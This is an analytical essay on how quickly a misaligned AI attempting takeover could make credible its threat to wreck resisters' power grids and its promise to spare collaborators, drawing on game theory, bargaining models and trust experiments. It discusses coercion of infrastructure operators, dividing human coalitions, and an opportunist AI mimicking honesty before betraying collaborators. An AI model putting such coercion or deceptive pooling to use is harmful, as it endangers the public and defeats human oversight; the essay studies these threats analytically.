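# How Quickly a Misaligned AI Could Build a Believed Reputation for Sparing Collaborators

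## The offer, the threat and what counts as a reputation

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Such a system might try to take power by force, but it could also bargain. If it convinced enough people that helping it was safe and fighting it was ruinous, it would meet less opposition than one would expect from its strength alone. The Mongols and other conquerors made this kind of offer to cities, and criminal gangs make it to their victims.

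Suppose an AI runs in data centres that draw their electricity from five regional power companies, and it can wreck each company's grid. It writes to all five, promising not to harm any company that keeps the power on, now or later, and threatening to wreck the grid of any company that cuts it off. If all five cut the power together, they can probably shut the AI down. If only one does, the AI will move its work to the other four regions and carry out the threat. Each company knows that the other four received the same letter, but not how they will respond.

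No known AI has built a reputation for sparing those who help it and harming those who do not, so the evidence on how quickly one could is indirect. It comes from game theory, experiments, the history of conquerors and criminals, and related behaviour in AI systems.

### Two halves of one offer

The letter contains a threat that the AI will harm resisters and an assurance that it will spare collaborators. A collaborator here is a person or group that helps the AI, or just stops opposing it, in the hope of safety. A resister is one that keeps opposing the AI after receiving the offer. The audience is the people who have yet to choose and who learn how the AI treated others.

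Coercion needs both a threat and an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, take this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The threat "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a choice only if stopping prevents the shot. A company that expects to lose its grid whatever it does has no reason to keep the power on. The assurance need not express goodwill. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, a Toda Peace Institute brief on North Korea, the message is only that the punishment depends on what the target does.

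The assurance does not have to be certain either. *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly, 2025), the introduction to the book *The Art of Coercion*, treats every concession as a bet that punishment will not follow. Suppose a company puts the chance of losing its grid at 90 per cent if it refuses and at 40 per cent if it complies. The assurance is poor, but complying still lowers the chance of losing the grid by 50 percentage points. Leaving aside the chance that resistance wins, the company therefore complies whenever what it gives up is worth less than half as much as the grid. The decision depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which an AI can widen by making either the threat or the assurance more believable.

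### Why words may not be enough

If war would hurt both an AI and its human opponents, one might expect them to settle. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) examines that expectation with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations. In the model, A and B contest a pot worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of it, and A wins with probability *p*, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 is better for both than war.

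The bargain can fail in two ways, and Goldstein argues that both are especially likely between AIs and humans. One is an information failure, in which the parties disagree about who would win. If each side in the example puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from war, the two claims add up to 1.12, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreement because AI benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, developers cannot work out an AI's plans from its internal workings, and there has been no earlier AI-human war to learn from. He concedes that the odds may be equally hard for both sides to estimate, which need not make them disagree. But he replies that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, that both have reason to bluff, and that many people would dismiss the AI as a tool and overrate their own chances. This last point is a guess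 about psychology, and people might change their minds after an AI wrecked one power grid.

The other failure is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Goldstein's main cause is a shift in power. An AI whose capabilities are growing can agree to a deal now and demand new terms later from a stronger position. Knowing this, the side losing power may prefer to fight while it still can. He also cites a shortage of focal points, which are conspicuous limits, such as a shoreline or the line between soldiers and civilians, where enemies can stop without a formal agreement. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, with each side sparing something the other values. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so humans may have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

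These arguments rest on the structure of the situation, and Goldstein doesn't estimate the probability of war. He also limits them to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger system would have as little reason to bargain with us as a person has to bargain with an anthill. Similarly, an AI would write such a letter to the power companies only while it could still gain something from their answer.

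Reputation bears on the commitment problem, but it differs from both a promise and a commitment. A promise is a statement of what an actor will do. A commitment is an arrangement that makes breaking the promise impossible, or worse for the actor than keeping it. A reputation is what an audience expects an actor to do because of what that actor has done before.

The AI can make a promise without giving anything up. A commitment would be worth more, but the companies would have to be able to check it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stress this problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It. They imagine a young AI that offers humanity a share of the future in exchange for being allowed to grow into a superintelligence. They argue that even if the AI could bind its later self, people could not tell a real commitment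 from a lie or an honest mistake, much as a buyer who knows nothing about engines cannot tell a sound used car from a broken one. They also predict from theory that an AI would break its word once nobody could punish it. No experiment has settled this, but their argument about checking commitments does not depend on it.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, is a little more hopeful about binding arrangements if people build them early. In Mohseni's model, a device that commits the AI to future terms would remove the commitment problem. But the device must bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and the parties must bargain over its terms. It therefore works best if people set it up while they still have leverage over the AI.

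An AI that cannot make a commitment people can check has only its record to persuade them. The reputation it builds does not bind it, and gives it a motive to keep its word only while it expects further deals. A reputation is also just what people believe about the AI, and they can be wrong. An AI could have a spotless record of sparing collaborators and still intend to harm all of them later. How quickly people come to believe the offer therefore does not indicate whether they are right to believe it.

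### Four steps from act to belief

A precedent is a past case, known to others, in which the AI spared or harmed someone. Four things have to happen before a precedent can influence a power company that has not yet answered the letter.

1. The AI acts. It wrecks the grid of a company that refused, or leaves alone the grid of a company that complied.
2. The remaining companies hear about it.
3. They attribute it to the right actor. A blackout can come from a storm, a faulty transformer or a human gang borrowing the AI's name, and an undamaged grid may only mean that the AI was unable to damage it.
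4. They take it to predict their own treatment. They may decide instead that the AI had a special reason in that one case, or that it was weaker then and could not afford to behave otherwise. They may also doubt that they face the same AI, since many copies of a model can run at once.

How quickly the AI can build a reputation depends mainly on the slowest step. Suppose that the AI destroys a grid in one minute, that the news takes a day to reach the other companies, and that investigators need three weeks to establish who did it. The precedent would take about 22 days to influence the other companies, and an AI that struck a thousand times faster would shorten that by less than a minute. Goldstein observes that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, which is a real advantage in a fight, but here it speeds up only the attack. Striking several grids in the same hour helps less than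 it seems to if every case waits for the same few investigators.

Some precedents never become known, because a company that gave in may keep quiet out of shame or fear of prosecution. The AI then gains no reputation from sparing it. Even a precedent that passes every step may do little to change an audience's beliefs, because the number of cases needed to convince people depends on what they believed beforehand.

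### What "quickly" could mean

The offer is useful to the AI only if people believe it before they have to answer, so "quickly" has to be measured against the length of the takeover attempt. Nobody knows how long an attempt would last.

If the attempt lasts days, the companies must choose based almost entirely on what the AI did before it began. The whole industry could hear within a day that the AI had wrecked a power grid, but the AI could not show within a week that it leaves collaborators alone for good. Speed also hurts the other side. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's point that rapid shifts of power leave the declining side less time to gather strength, find allies or seek an accommodation. A very short attempt may therefore succeed or fail largely regardless of the AI's reputation.

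Over months, by contrast, investigators can trace attacks, news of several cases can spread, and the earliest collaborators can report that they are still unharmed. The AI may also be able to adjust, for instance by publicising a case that the audience missed.

The audience most needs to know how the AI treats collaborators who have stopped being useful to it, and only an attempt lasting years would let them see this. But a long attempt gives resisters time to build spare equipment and organise. It also gives the AI time to change, so its conduct in the first year may be weak evidence of how a much stronger system would behave in the third.

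### Why each group watches the others

All of this matters more because each company's safety also depends on how the others answer. The five can probably win together, but any one of them loses alone, so each has to guess what the others will do. Goldstein repeats Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Goldstein is describing AIs that fail to combine against humans, but the logic applies equally to humans who fail to combine against an AI.

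Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt or assurance game (a separate use of the word "assurance"). Goldstein's numerical version concerns the choice between total and limited war, but the same payoffs fit two groups facing an AI. If both resist, each gets 0.4. If only one resists, it gets 0 and the one that submits gets 0.3. If both submit, each gets 0.1. Resisting is then the better choice only for a group that thinks the other is more likely than not to resist. If people come to believe the AI's assurance, so that joint submission looks worth 0.2, each group must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will resist before it does so itself. A precedent of sparing collaborators makes submission look better and gives each group reason to suspect that the other has noticed this too, so both can submit even though both would have preferred to resist together.

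Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a larger version of the problem. Their subject is disunity among people whose livelihoods AI may replace, and no AI in their model promises anybody anything. A human movement in *m* parts fights a series of battles against an opposing movement in *n* parts whose total strength is *s* times as great. The human side wins the conflict once it is *n* battles ahead and loses once it is *m* battles behind. In the simplest version its chance of winning is

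*q* = [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*] / [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*)],

unless *sm* = *n*, when it is *m*/(*m* + *n*). Against a united opponent twice as strong (*n* = 1, *s* = 2), the formula gives one united movement a 33 per cent chance, two parts 24 per cent and five parts 10 per cent. Unity is not always best. Against a weak and scattered opponent an extra part can help, because it is one more battle that the other side must win. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is optimal once the opponent is strong enough.

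Park and Tegmark then ask whether the members will unite. Each member loses an amount *c* by joining, win or lose, and any member can veto the union. A member agrees only if the value it places on its side's victory, multiplied by the rise in the chance of winning, exceeds *c*. When five parts become one, that chance rises by about 23 percentage points, so a member who values victory at six times *c* agrees. A member they call a collaborationist expects to benefit from the opponent's victory and refuses however small *c* is. A defeatist refuses because the opponent looks unbeatable whether or not the members unite.

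The AI's letter would act on the same quantities, although Park and Tegmark do not apply their model this way. A company that believes the assurance expects to lose less from defeat. If that halves the value it puts on winning, to three times the cost, it vetoes. A company that believes the threat expects a higher cost of joining, and doubling *c* has the same effect as halving the value of winning. Since one veto is enough, the AI would need to convince only one company in five. The single-veto assumption is harsh, because a real coalition could often go ahead without its most frightened member. Park and Tegmark's historical support is also thin. It consists of a handful of chosen cases, such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign, and they call it preliminary.

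Companies that respond separately may not even get good terms for submitting. In Mohseni's model, when an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had if bargaining had failed. A power company that submitted could therefore end up hardly better off than if its grid had been wrecked. A coalition that jointly controls the supply keeps its leverage as long as the AI needs the electricity.

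## How many precedents it takes to change a belief

A power company answering the AI's letter has to judge whether submission is safer than resistance. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that the AI spares it if it submits, *w* the chance that resistance succeeds, and *h* the chance that the AI harms resisters after defeating them. A company that resists escapes harm if resistance succeeds, or if resistance fails and the AI does not carry out the threat. A company that cares only about escaping harm therefore submits when

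*p* > *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *h*).

Suppose resistance has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. If the company thinks the likelihood that the AI will punish defeated resisters, *h*, is 90 per cent, it submits once *p* passes 0.37. If it thinks *h* is 50 per cent, *p* has to pass 0.65. Harming resisters therefore means the AI needs less proof that it spares collaborators. The threshold is higher when the resisters are united. In Park and Tegmark's example, a side split into five has a 10 per cent chance of victory and a united side has a 33 per cent chance. With *h* at 0.9, the thresholds are 0.19 for the split side and 0.40 for the united one.

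The formula leaves out what the company gives up by submitting, and how the human winners would treat collaborators if the other companies won without them. Both would raise the *p* needed for the company to submit. The formula also treats *w* as fixed, although one company out of five can shift it by its own choice. Still, 0.37 and 0.65 are useful benchmarks for estimating how many precedents it would take to raise *p* enough.

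### The chain store and its rivals

Economists usually begin with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a simple version. A chain has a branch in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival enters, the chain can start a price war, which costs each side 1, or accommodate the rival, which gives the chain 0 and the rival *b*. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets more than 1, so a price war is worthwhile for the chain if it keeps the next rival out. In the power-company case, the AI is the chain, cutting off the electricity is opening a shop, and wrecking the grid is the price war.

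The argument works backwards from the last town, where the chain has no later rivals to deter. The chain would accommodate there, so the last rival enters. Since that rival will enter anyway, the chain gains nothing by fighting in the second-to-last town. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because hardly anyone would behave that way. Wolitzky considers a game of a thousand towns in which the chain has fought the first hundred rivals, and asks what rival 101 should do when the backward argument has just failed a hundred times in a row.

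David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox in 1982 by dropping the assumption that rivals know exactly what the chain wants. In their models, each rival thinks there is a small probability that the chain is "tough", meaning that it always fights, even at a loss. A possible kind of actor that always follows one rule, such as the tough chain, is called a commitment type.

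That small doubt gives an ordinary chain a reason to fight. If ordinary chains always gave in, a single price war would prove that a chain was tough and scare off every later rival, so an ordinary chain would want to start one too. It therefore imitates the tough chain. The rivals know it may be imitating, but they also know it will fight as long as imitating is profitable, so they stay out until near the end.

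The length of that end phase depends on how strongly rivals suspect at the start that the chain is tough, and hardly at all on the number of towns. Suppose each rival would gain as much from accommodation as it would lose in a price war, and initially sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough. Rivals then begin to test the chain only when about ten towns remain, whether the game started with fifty towns or a thousand. In the longer game, the chain deters about 990 rivals without fighting any of them.

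In principle, an audience can believe a threat with no precedents if it sees some chance that the threatener is ruthless and expects many more encounters. But the suspicion has to match the claim being made. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the chain always accommodates changes nothing. Likewise, suspecting that an AI is utterly ruthless gives people a reason to believe its threat, but not its assurance that it will spare collaborators.

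### A ceiling on the number of surprises

The 1982 results depend on exactly which types the audience considers possible. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine avoided this dependence by letting the audience consider many types at once and asking how often it could be badly wrong about an actor that always follows one rule. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, another set of MIT slides, proves their answer in a few lines using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

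An audience might start by giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 that an AI is the sparing type, which spares everyone who submits. Each time a company submits, the audience estimates the chance that the AI will spare it, averaged over all the types the AI might be. The sparing type would certainly spare the company, so if the AI does spare it, Bayes' rule divides the audience's belief in the sparing type by that estimate. If the estimate was 0.37, the belief grows by a factor of 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Six such surprises raise it from 0.001 to about 0.39. A seventh would raise it above 1, which is impossible, so an AI that always spares submitters can surprise this audience that much at most six times.

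In general, if the actor always keeps to its rule, there can be at most

log(prior) / log(*q*)

cases in which the audience gives that conduct a probability below *q*. Rounded down, the formula gives these ceilings for the two benchmarks:

| Prior belief in the sparing type | Most cases with *p* below 0.37 | Most cases with *p* below 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 16 |
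| 1 in a million | 13 | 32 |
| 1 in a billion | 20 | 48 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

An audience a thousand times more sceptical needs only about twice as many cases, because each surprise multiplies the belief instead of adding to it. No number of cases would persuade an audience whose prior is exactly zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone would have that prior if the MIRI researchers had wholly convinced them that an AI breaks its word once nobody can punish it. Nobody has measured the prior the public would have about an AI trying to take power, so every row of the table is a supposition.

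The figures are upper limits, and the true number can be much lower, depending on how often the audience expects the other types to spare a submitter. If it expects them to do so one time in ten, then starting from a prior of 1 in 1,000, three cases of sparing raise *p* from 0.10 to 0.55, and a fourth raises it above 0.9. If the audience expects the other types to spare half the time, *p* starts at 0.5, already over the lower bar, but takes nine cases to pass 0.65. This second audience learns less from each case because it already thought the AI was fairly likely to spare the submitter.

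The audience can also come to expect the AI to spare collaborators without concluding that it is the sparing type. Wolitzky stresses that a long run of the same conduct may convince people only that the conduct will continue. That is enough for someone who deals with the actor once and leaves, as Fudenberg and Levine assumed the audience would. A power company would have to deal with the AI for years and could fear that its conduct would change.

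Reporting errors increase the number of precedents needed. Mailath explains that when the audience sees the actor's conduct only through noisy signals, the time it needs depends on both the noise and the prior. If other types spare collaborators half the time and every report is accurate, ten cases raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to roughly even odds. If one report in ten is wrong, reaching even odds takes about 19 cases on average.

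Doubt about whether the actor is still the same actor has a similar effect. Wolitzky describes a result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson for an actor that may at any time be replaced by a new one drawn from the original range of types. The actor can still benefit from a reputation after a long history, but only as much as a newcomer whose prior was the original one multiplied by the chance of replacement. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement per case, a prior of 1 in 1,000 effectively becomes 1 in 100,000. The formula's limit would then be roughly 11 and 26 surprises at the two benchmarks. An AI that might alter itself or be retrained by its developers would face such doubts.

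Most of these numbers are large for an AI that has written to only five power companies, though none would be large for a business building a commercial reputation. Even the upper bound of six, for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a strong threat, exceeds the number of companies it wrote to. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem guarantees the actor a good outcome only if it is patient enough to accept early refusals and has enough encounters left to make up for them. The AI would have to build most of its record on smaller parties, such as contractors or individual employees, and hope that the companies thought those cases relevant to their own.

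### Why a thousand cases can count as one

The formula depends on the number of cases, not on how long they take. Sixteen cases could happen in an afternoon or over sixteen years, so an AI that can deal with thousands of people at once might seem able to build its reputation in an hour.

The number of precedents needed depends on how much each one reveals that the others do not. Suppose the audience initially puts the probability that the AI is the sparing type at 1 in 1,000, and that any other type would spare a submitter half the time. If the AI makes ten separate decisions and spares the submitter each time, belief in the sparing type rises to about 50 per cent, because another type would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the same record. If the AI instead makes a single decision to spare everyone this week, and applies it to a thousand people, another type would have a one-in-two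 chance of producing that record. Belief then rises only from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent, the same as if the AI had spared one person.

Cases that happen together tend to share a cause. An AI that spares a thousand submitters on the same day may do so because it needs all of them that day. Cases become separate evidence when their circumstances differ enough that a less reliable actor would have behaved differently in some of them. Spreading the cases over months would not achieve this by itself if one standing order still covered them all.

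In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) studied an incumbent that faces several rivals, each of whom watches all the contests. When the rivals come one after another, adding more of them can make reputation dominate the game. They found conditions under which the same holds when the incumbent faces all the rivals at once, but in other set-ups adding simultaneous rivals has a very different effect. Results for a sequence of opponents therefore do not necessarily apply to an AI that confronts everyone at once.

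An audience learns little from even a separate decision if almost any actor would have made it. If the audience thinks that other types would spare a submitter 95 per cent of the time, because harming one would gain them nothing, it needs about 135 cases to move from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to even odds.

### The first company to submit

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI already has submitters it can spare. At the start of its campaign it has none, and until somebody submits, nobody can see how it treats those who do. The AI doesn't have this problem when showing that it punishes resistance, because it can punish any company that refuses its offer.

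The mathematics has the same gap. When Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem in 1992 to games in which one side moves first, they had to weaken the guarantee because, as Wolitzky explains, the audience in such games may hold wrong beliefs about conduct it never tests. If all five companies refuse, an AI that would have spared them and an AI that would have betrayed them leave the same record, and fifty more refusals would not distinguish them. The ceiling of six surprises doesn't help the AI here, because there are no cases of sparing to surprise anyone.

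Some company could still submit first, because companies differ in how high *p* must be before they submit. One that sees a 5 per cent chance of successful resistance and is 95 per cent sure of punishment submits once *p* passes about 0.10. It may submit on little more than a guess, and its survival then becomes evidence for companies with higher thresholds. The AI can also lower these thresholds by harming resisters. It would thus have reason to establish the threat first, so that some companies submit and it can then spare them.

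However, each company would rather see another go first, because the first takes a risk and all the others learn from it. If they have months to decide, some may wait for most of that time. A short deadline would prevent this, but the companies would then be unable to learn from anyone's example and would have to rely on what they believed before the letter came.

### When newcomers see only part of the record

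The ceilings above also assume that everyone sees the whole record. A power company would more likely know of a few cases in detail and otherwise watch what its neighbours did. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) models a similar market, motivated by retail markets in developing countries. A patient seller meets a long line of buyers, one at a time. Each buyer sees what every earlier buyer chose, but knows the quality of only the last *K* products, or of a limited sample.

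Pei proves that for any finite *K*, and however patient the seller, such a market has equilibria in which the seller earns no more from good conduct than it would with no reputation. Buyers learn in these equilibria, but too slowly for the seller to benefit.

One of Pei's examples shows why patience makes the wait for trust longer. Supplying high quality costs the seller 1, and a seller whom buyers trust earns 2 per sale while supplying it. Play starts in a phase of distrust and moves to trust as soon as one buyer takes the risk. Suppose the seller values each later sale 1 per cent less than the one before. Earning 2 per sale indefinitely is worth so much that the seller will pay 1 today for about a 0.5 per cent chance that the next buyer starts to trust it. Buyers can therefore respond that rarely without discouraging the seller, and a seller who always supplied high quality would then wait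 about 200 sales on average. If the seller discounts by only 0.1 per cent, a chance of about 0.05 per cent is enough, and the average wait grows to about 2,000 sales.

An AI willing to wait years to benefit from its reputation might therefore have to wait years for people to believe it. But Pei shows only that this outcome is possible, and other equilibria of the same game may be much better for the seller.

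In a later model from *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023), by contrast, the seller secures the full value of a good reputation in every equilibrium, even if buyers can see only one past sale. Each buyer sees how often the seller behaved well and badly in its last *K* sales, but not the order of those sales or the earlier buyers' choices. The proof assumes that good conduct costs the seller less when buyers trust the seller. Under that assumption, the seller never gains by running its reputation down and rebuilding it later, so buyers can safely take a clean recent record as a sign of good conduct today.

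If the power companies resemble these buyers, a few recent cases might be enough to change their beliefs. If they also watch one another refuse, the market could get stuck, as in the 2020 model. The condition on costs is plausible while the AI needs the companies' electricity, because wrecking a supplier's grid would hurt the AI too. It is doubtful once the AI has another source of power.

A longer record would not reliably speed up learning in the 2020 model. Pei finds that an inspector can reliably speed it up by certifying some of the good products now on sale, even if only the current buyer sees the certificate. The certificate must be impossible to forge or to attach to a bad product. Announcing only the bad products does not work. For a power company, the equivalent would be proof of how the AI is treating the company now, which is close to the checkable commitment that the AI could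 not offer in the first place.

In the basic theory, one harmed collaborator destroys the AI's reputation, because the sparing type never harms any. Pei shows that a long record can also make this loss less damaging. Suppose buyers can see the last 36 sales and expect an ordinary seller to cheat once in every 36. A buyer who finds one bad sale in the record then puts the chance of being cheated today at about 3 per cent, and buys anyway. The seller can therefore keep cheating at that rate.

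Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, derives a similar leniency from a different assumption, that people allow for accidents. A creditor whose cheque has not arrived may think it got lost in the post, and gives a borrower with a good history more time than one with a bad history. An AI with a long record of sparing people might similarly be able to pass off a betrayal as a mistake.

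### How quickly people learn in the laboratory

All of this assumes that the audience calculates perfectly. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the theory on real people with a lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid or defaulted. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying more profitable, and told everyone how common these honest borrowers were. The theory implies that ordinary borrowers should imitate the honest ones early on and default increasingly often towards the end.

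Camerer and Weigelt found roughly that pattern, but only after the players had played the whole eight-loan game many times. Borrowers also repaid more often, and for longer, than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt explained this by supposing that lenders arrived with a "homemade" belief that about 17 per cent of the ordinary borrowers would act honestly too. Schmidt reports that 10 per cent of borrowers had honest payoffs in three experiments and 33 per cent did in another three. The estimate was close to 17 per cent in both versions, and also in a further set with no honest borrowers.

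If people approached the AI with a prior of 17 per cent, Fudenberg and Levine's formula would allow at most one surprise at the 0.37 benchmark and four at 0.65, so the AI would build its reputation quickly. But the 17 per cent figure describes what people in a laboratory expected of one another when small sums were at stake. People would probably have a much lower prior for an AI that had just threatened the electricity supply.

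The estimate is also less reliable than its repetition suggests. Schmidt notes that Camerer and Weigelt calculated it from a single round of each game. When he fitted several models to all the data, the size of the correction each model needed varied between experimental designs. He also describes an experiment in which John Neral and Jack Ochs repeated the lending game over six rounds and then reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. In theory, the borrowers should have behaved as before and the lenders should have lent less often. Neither happened, which no homemade prior can explain.

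Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin, whose results Schmidt also summarises, tested the chain-store game in the laboratory. They found no sign of the complete unravelling that Selten's backward argument implies, even when they had created no tough chains. Players regularly built reputations, though again in ways that departed from the theory.

People in these games may not update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2019) analyzes about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round lending and chain-store games. In its model, the short-term players learn from experience by a simple rule, and some long-term players notice this and "teach" them. The model fits the data only modestly better than one in which everybody plays an equilibrium with errors, so we can't tell much about how people reason from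 their choices in these games.

A good record also seems to help less than the theory implies. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) compared games in which short-term players could see a long-term player's past choices with games in which they could not. Visibility seldom hurt the long-term player, but it helped less than the theory predicted. When protecting a reputation conflicted with concern for others, players acted on that concern.

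Humans played both sides in the lending experiments, but *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems as the party that has to earn trust. Its three studies included 975 people, and each group of 15 players had 5 selectors and 10 candidates. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector asked both the same question, read their answers, and then either kept the points or invested them in one candidate. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. In the first study, the bots returned about 19 points on average and the humans about 11.

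When the experimenters hid which candidates were bots, selectors did not learn in nine rounds that the bots were more generous. They chose humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent, although the bots' much longer messages made them identifiable. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' meanness to bots. In an 18-round version, selectors came to choose bots more often than humans, but they also became more likely to keep their points and trust nobody.

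Selectors changed their beliefs faster when candidates were labelled as human or bot. In a ten-round study with these labels, they chose bots 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent in the first two rounds, then bots 54 per cent and humans 39 per cent in the last five. The same reversal occurred in the 18-round study. About five rounds were therefore enough to reverse their initial preference for humans, although they still underestimated how much the bots would return. Selectors could not follow any one bot from round to round, so they learned about bots as a group, and the bots behaved much alike. Copies of an AI that behaved differently from one another would have been harder to learn about.

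Even in the first two rounds, selectors avoided bots although they expected no less from them than from humans. People may therefore want a higher *p* from an AI than the submission formula implies. Selectors also risked only a small bonus, on bots that had threatened nobody, so the power companies would probably learn more slowly than the five rounds suggest.

Selectors in this experiment could also learn how generous the bots were without ever choosing one. Jiang and colleagues had both candidates commit to a return before they knew whom the selector had picked, then showed the selector both figures. By contrast, a power company that refuses the AI's offer never finds out how the AI would have treated it.

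## Why sparing is harder to prove than harming

An AI's threat to harm resisters can become believable well before its assurance that it will spare collaborators. When the AI wrecks a resister's grid, the other companies can see the full extent of the harm that same day, and nothing the AI does later will undo it. Leaving a collaborator's grid alone shows them only that the AI has spared it so far, and the AI could still wreck it tomorrow.

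Schelling noticed this difference in dealings between states. Cebul and colleagues quote his remark that the assurances that accompany a demand for action are "harder to demonstrate in advance" unless the coercer has a long record of keeping its word. He thought the problem was milder in deterrence, where the coercer asks the target to refrain from something and shows restraint by leaving the target alone. The AI's letter resembles deterrence, because the AI asks the companies not to cut the power and has not yet harmed them. But an earlier attack would have exposed the AI, so its good behaviour before the letter is weak evidence of how it will behave once it no longer has to hide.

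A rough calculation shows how slowly a record of sparing builds. Suppose an observer has no idea how likely the AI is to leave a collaborator alone in any given week, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* safe weeks, Bayes' rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* weeks will be safe too. After one safe week, the chance of a second is two-thirds, but the chance of a safe year is less than 4 per cent. After a whole safe year, the chance of another is about even, and the chance of ten more is about 9 per cent. Real observers would know more, but without other information a safe record is a fair guide only to a future period of about the same length.

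Believing the threat requires a much shorter forecast than believing the promise to spare collaborators. A company that refuses to collaborate wants to know whether the AI will wreck its grid in the next few days. An attack on a neighbour last week is good evidence that it will, though engineers may since have fixed the vulnerability the AI used, or the neighbour may have been unusually exposed. Even one attack shows that the AI is able and willing to attack some targets, but it could spare any number of collaborators now and still attack them later.

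### Good conduct that a betrayer would copy

The calculation above treats betrayal as a matter of chance. But an AI that planned to betray its collaborators would choose when to do it, and until then it would treat them exactly as an honest AI would, which game theorists call pooling.

Suppose a company thinks an AI could be one of three kinds. It assigns a probability of 10 per cent to an honest AI, which always spares collaborators; 30 per cent to an opportunist, which spares them until it has won and then harms them; and 60 per cent to a brute, which spares only one collaborator in ten. The company updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the AI spares a collaborator.

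| Cases of sparing seen | Honest | Opportunist | Brute | Chance that the AI spares the next submitter for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 | 22% | 65% | 13% | 88% |
| 2 | 25% | 74% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Two cases almost rule out the brute, but they don't help distinguish the honest AI from the opportunist, because both were certain to spare the collaborator. The likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other, is therefore 1. The honest AI stays one-third as likely as the opportunist however many such cases the record contains.

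The company soon becomes nearly certain that the AI will spare the next submitter for now. But its belief that the sparing will be permanent can never exceed 25 per cent, which is below even the lower benchmark of 37 per cent. The AI's good conduct also raises the company's estimate of the probability that the AI is an opportunist from 30 to 75 per cent.

An opportunist has good reason to act as a trustworthy party would. In an example Mailath uses, a firm earns 2 from each trusting customer if it works hard. It can earn 3 by cheating one of them, but if customers then stop trusting it, it earns only 1 from each later customer. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 on every later customer, so it is profitable only if the firm expects, on average, fewer than one more customer. An AI mid-takeover would expect to bargain with many more people, so even a treacherous one would keep its word for now.

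### An audience that has to live with the AI

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem assumes an audience that deals with the actor only once. Wolitzky explains why the theorem fails for an audience, such as the power companies, that must deal with the actor for years.

A long record of sparing those who submit shows the companies how the AI behaves while they resist, but not how it would behave if they stopped. They could suspect that the AI plans to spare everyone who submits until the last company stops resisting, then turn on all of them. Until that point, an AI with this plan would leave the same record as an honest one. A company that takes this suspicion seriously may have reason to keep resisting, however many contractors the AI has spared.

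Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that the actor can still build a reputation if its usual conduct already holds the audience to the worst outcome the actor could force on it, so that a switch cannot leave the audience worse off. The chain-store game meets this condition because a rival that stays out of town earns 0, and the chain cannot reduce that further. A chain can therefore build a reputation for fighting even against patient rivals. The AI's assurance does not meet the condition, because a company that submits could still lose its grid.

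Noise can also help. Two 1996 papers, one by Masaki Aoyagi and one by Marco Celentani and three co-authors, study audiences that see conduct only through signals that any behaviour could have produced by accident. Unintended situations then sometimes arise, and the audience also learns how the actor responds to them. For instance, a false report that the last company had given in might lead an opportunistic AI to reveal its intentions early. However, the AI could guard against this by checking that resistance was over before it turned on anyone.

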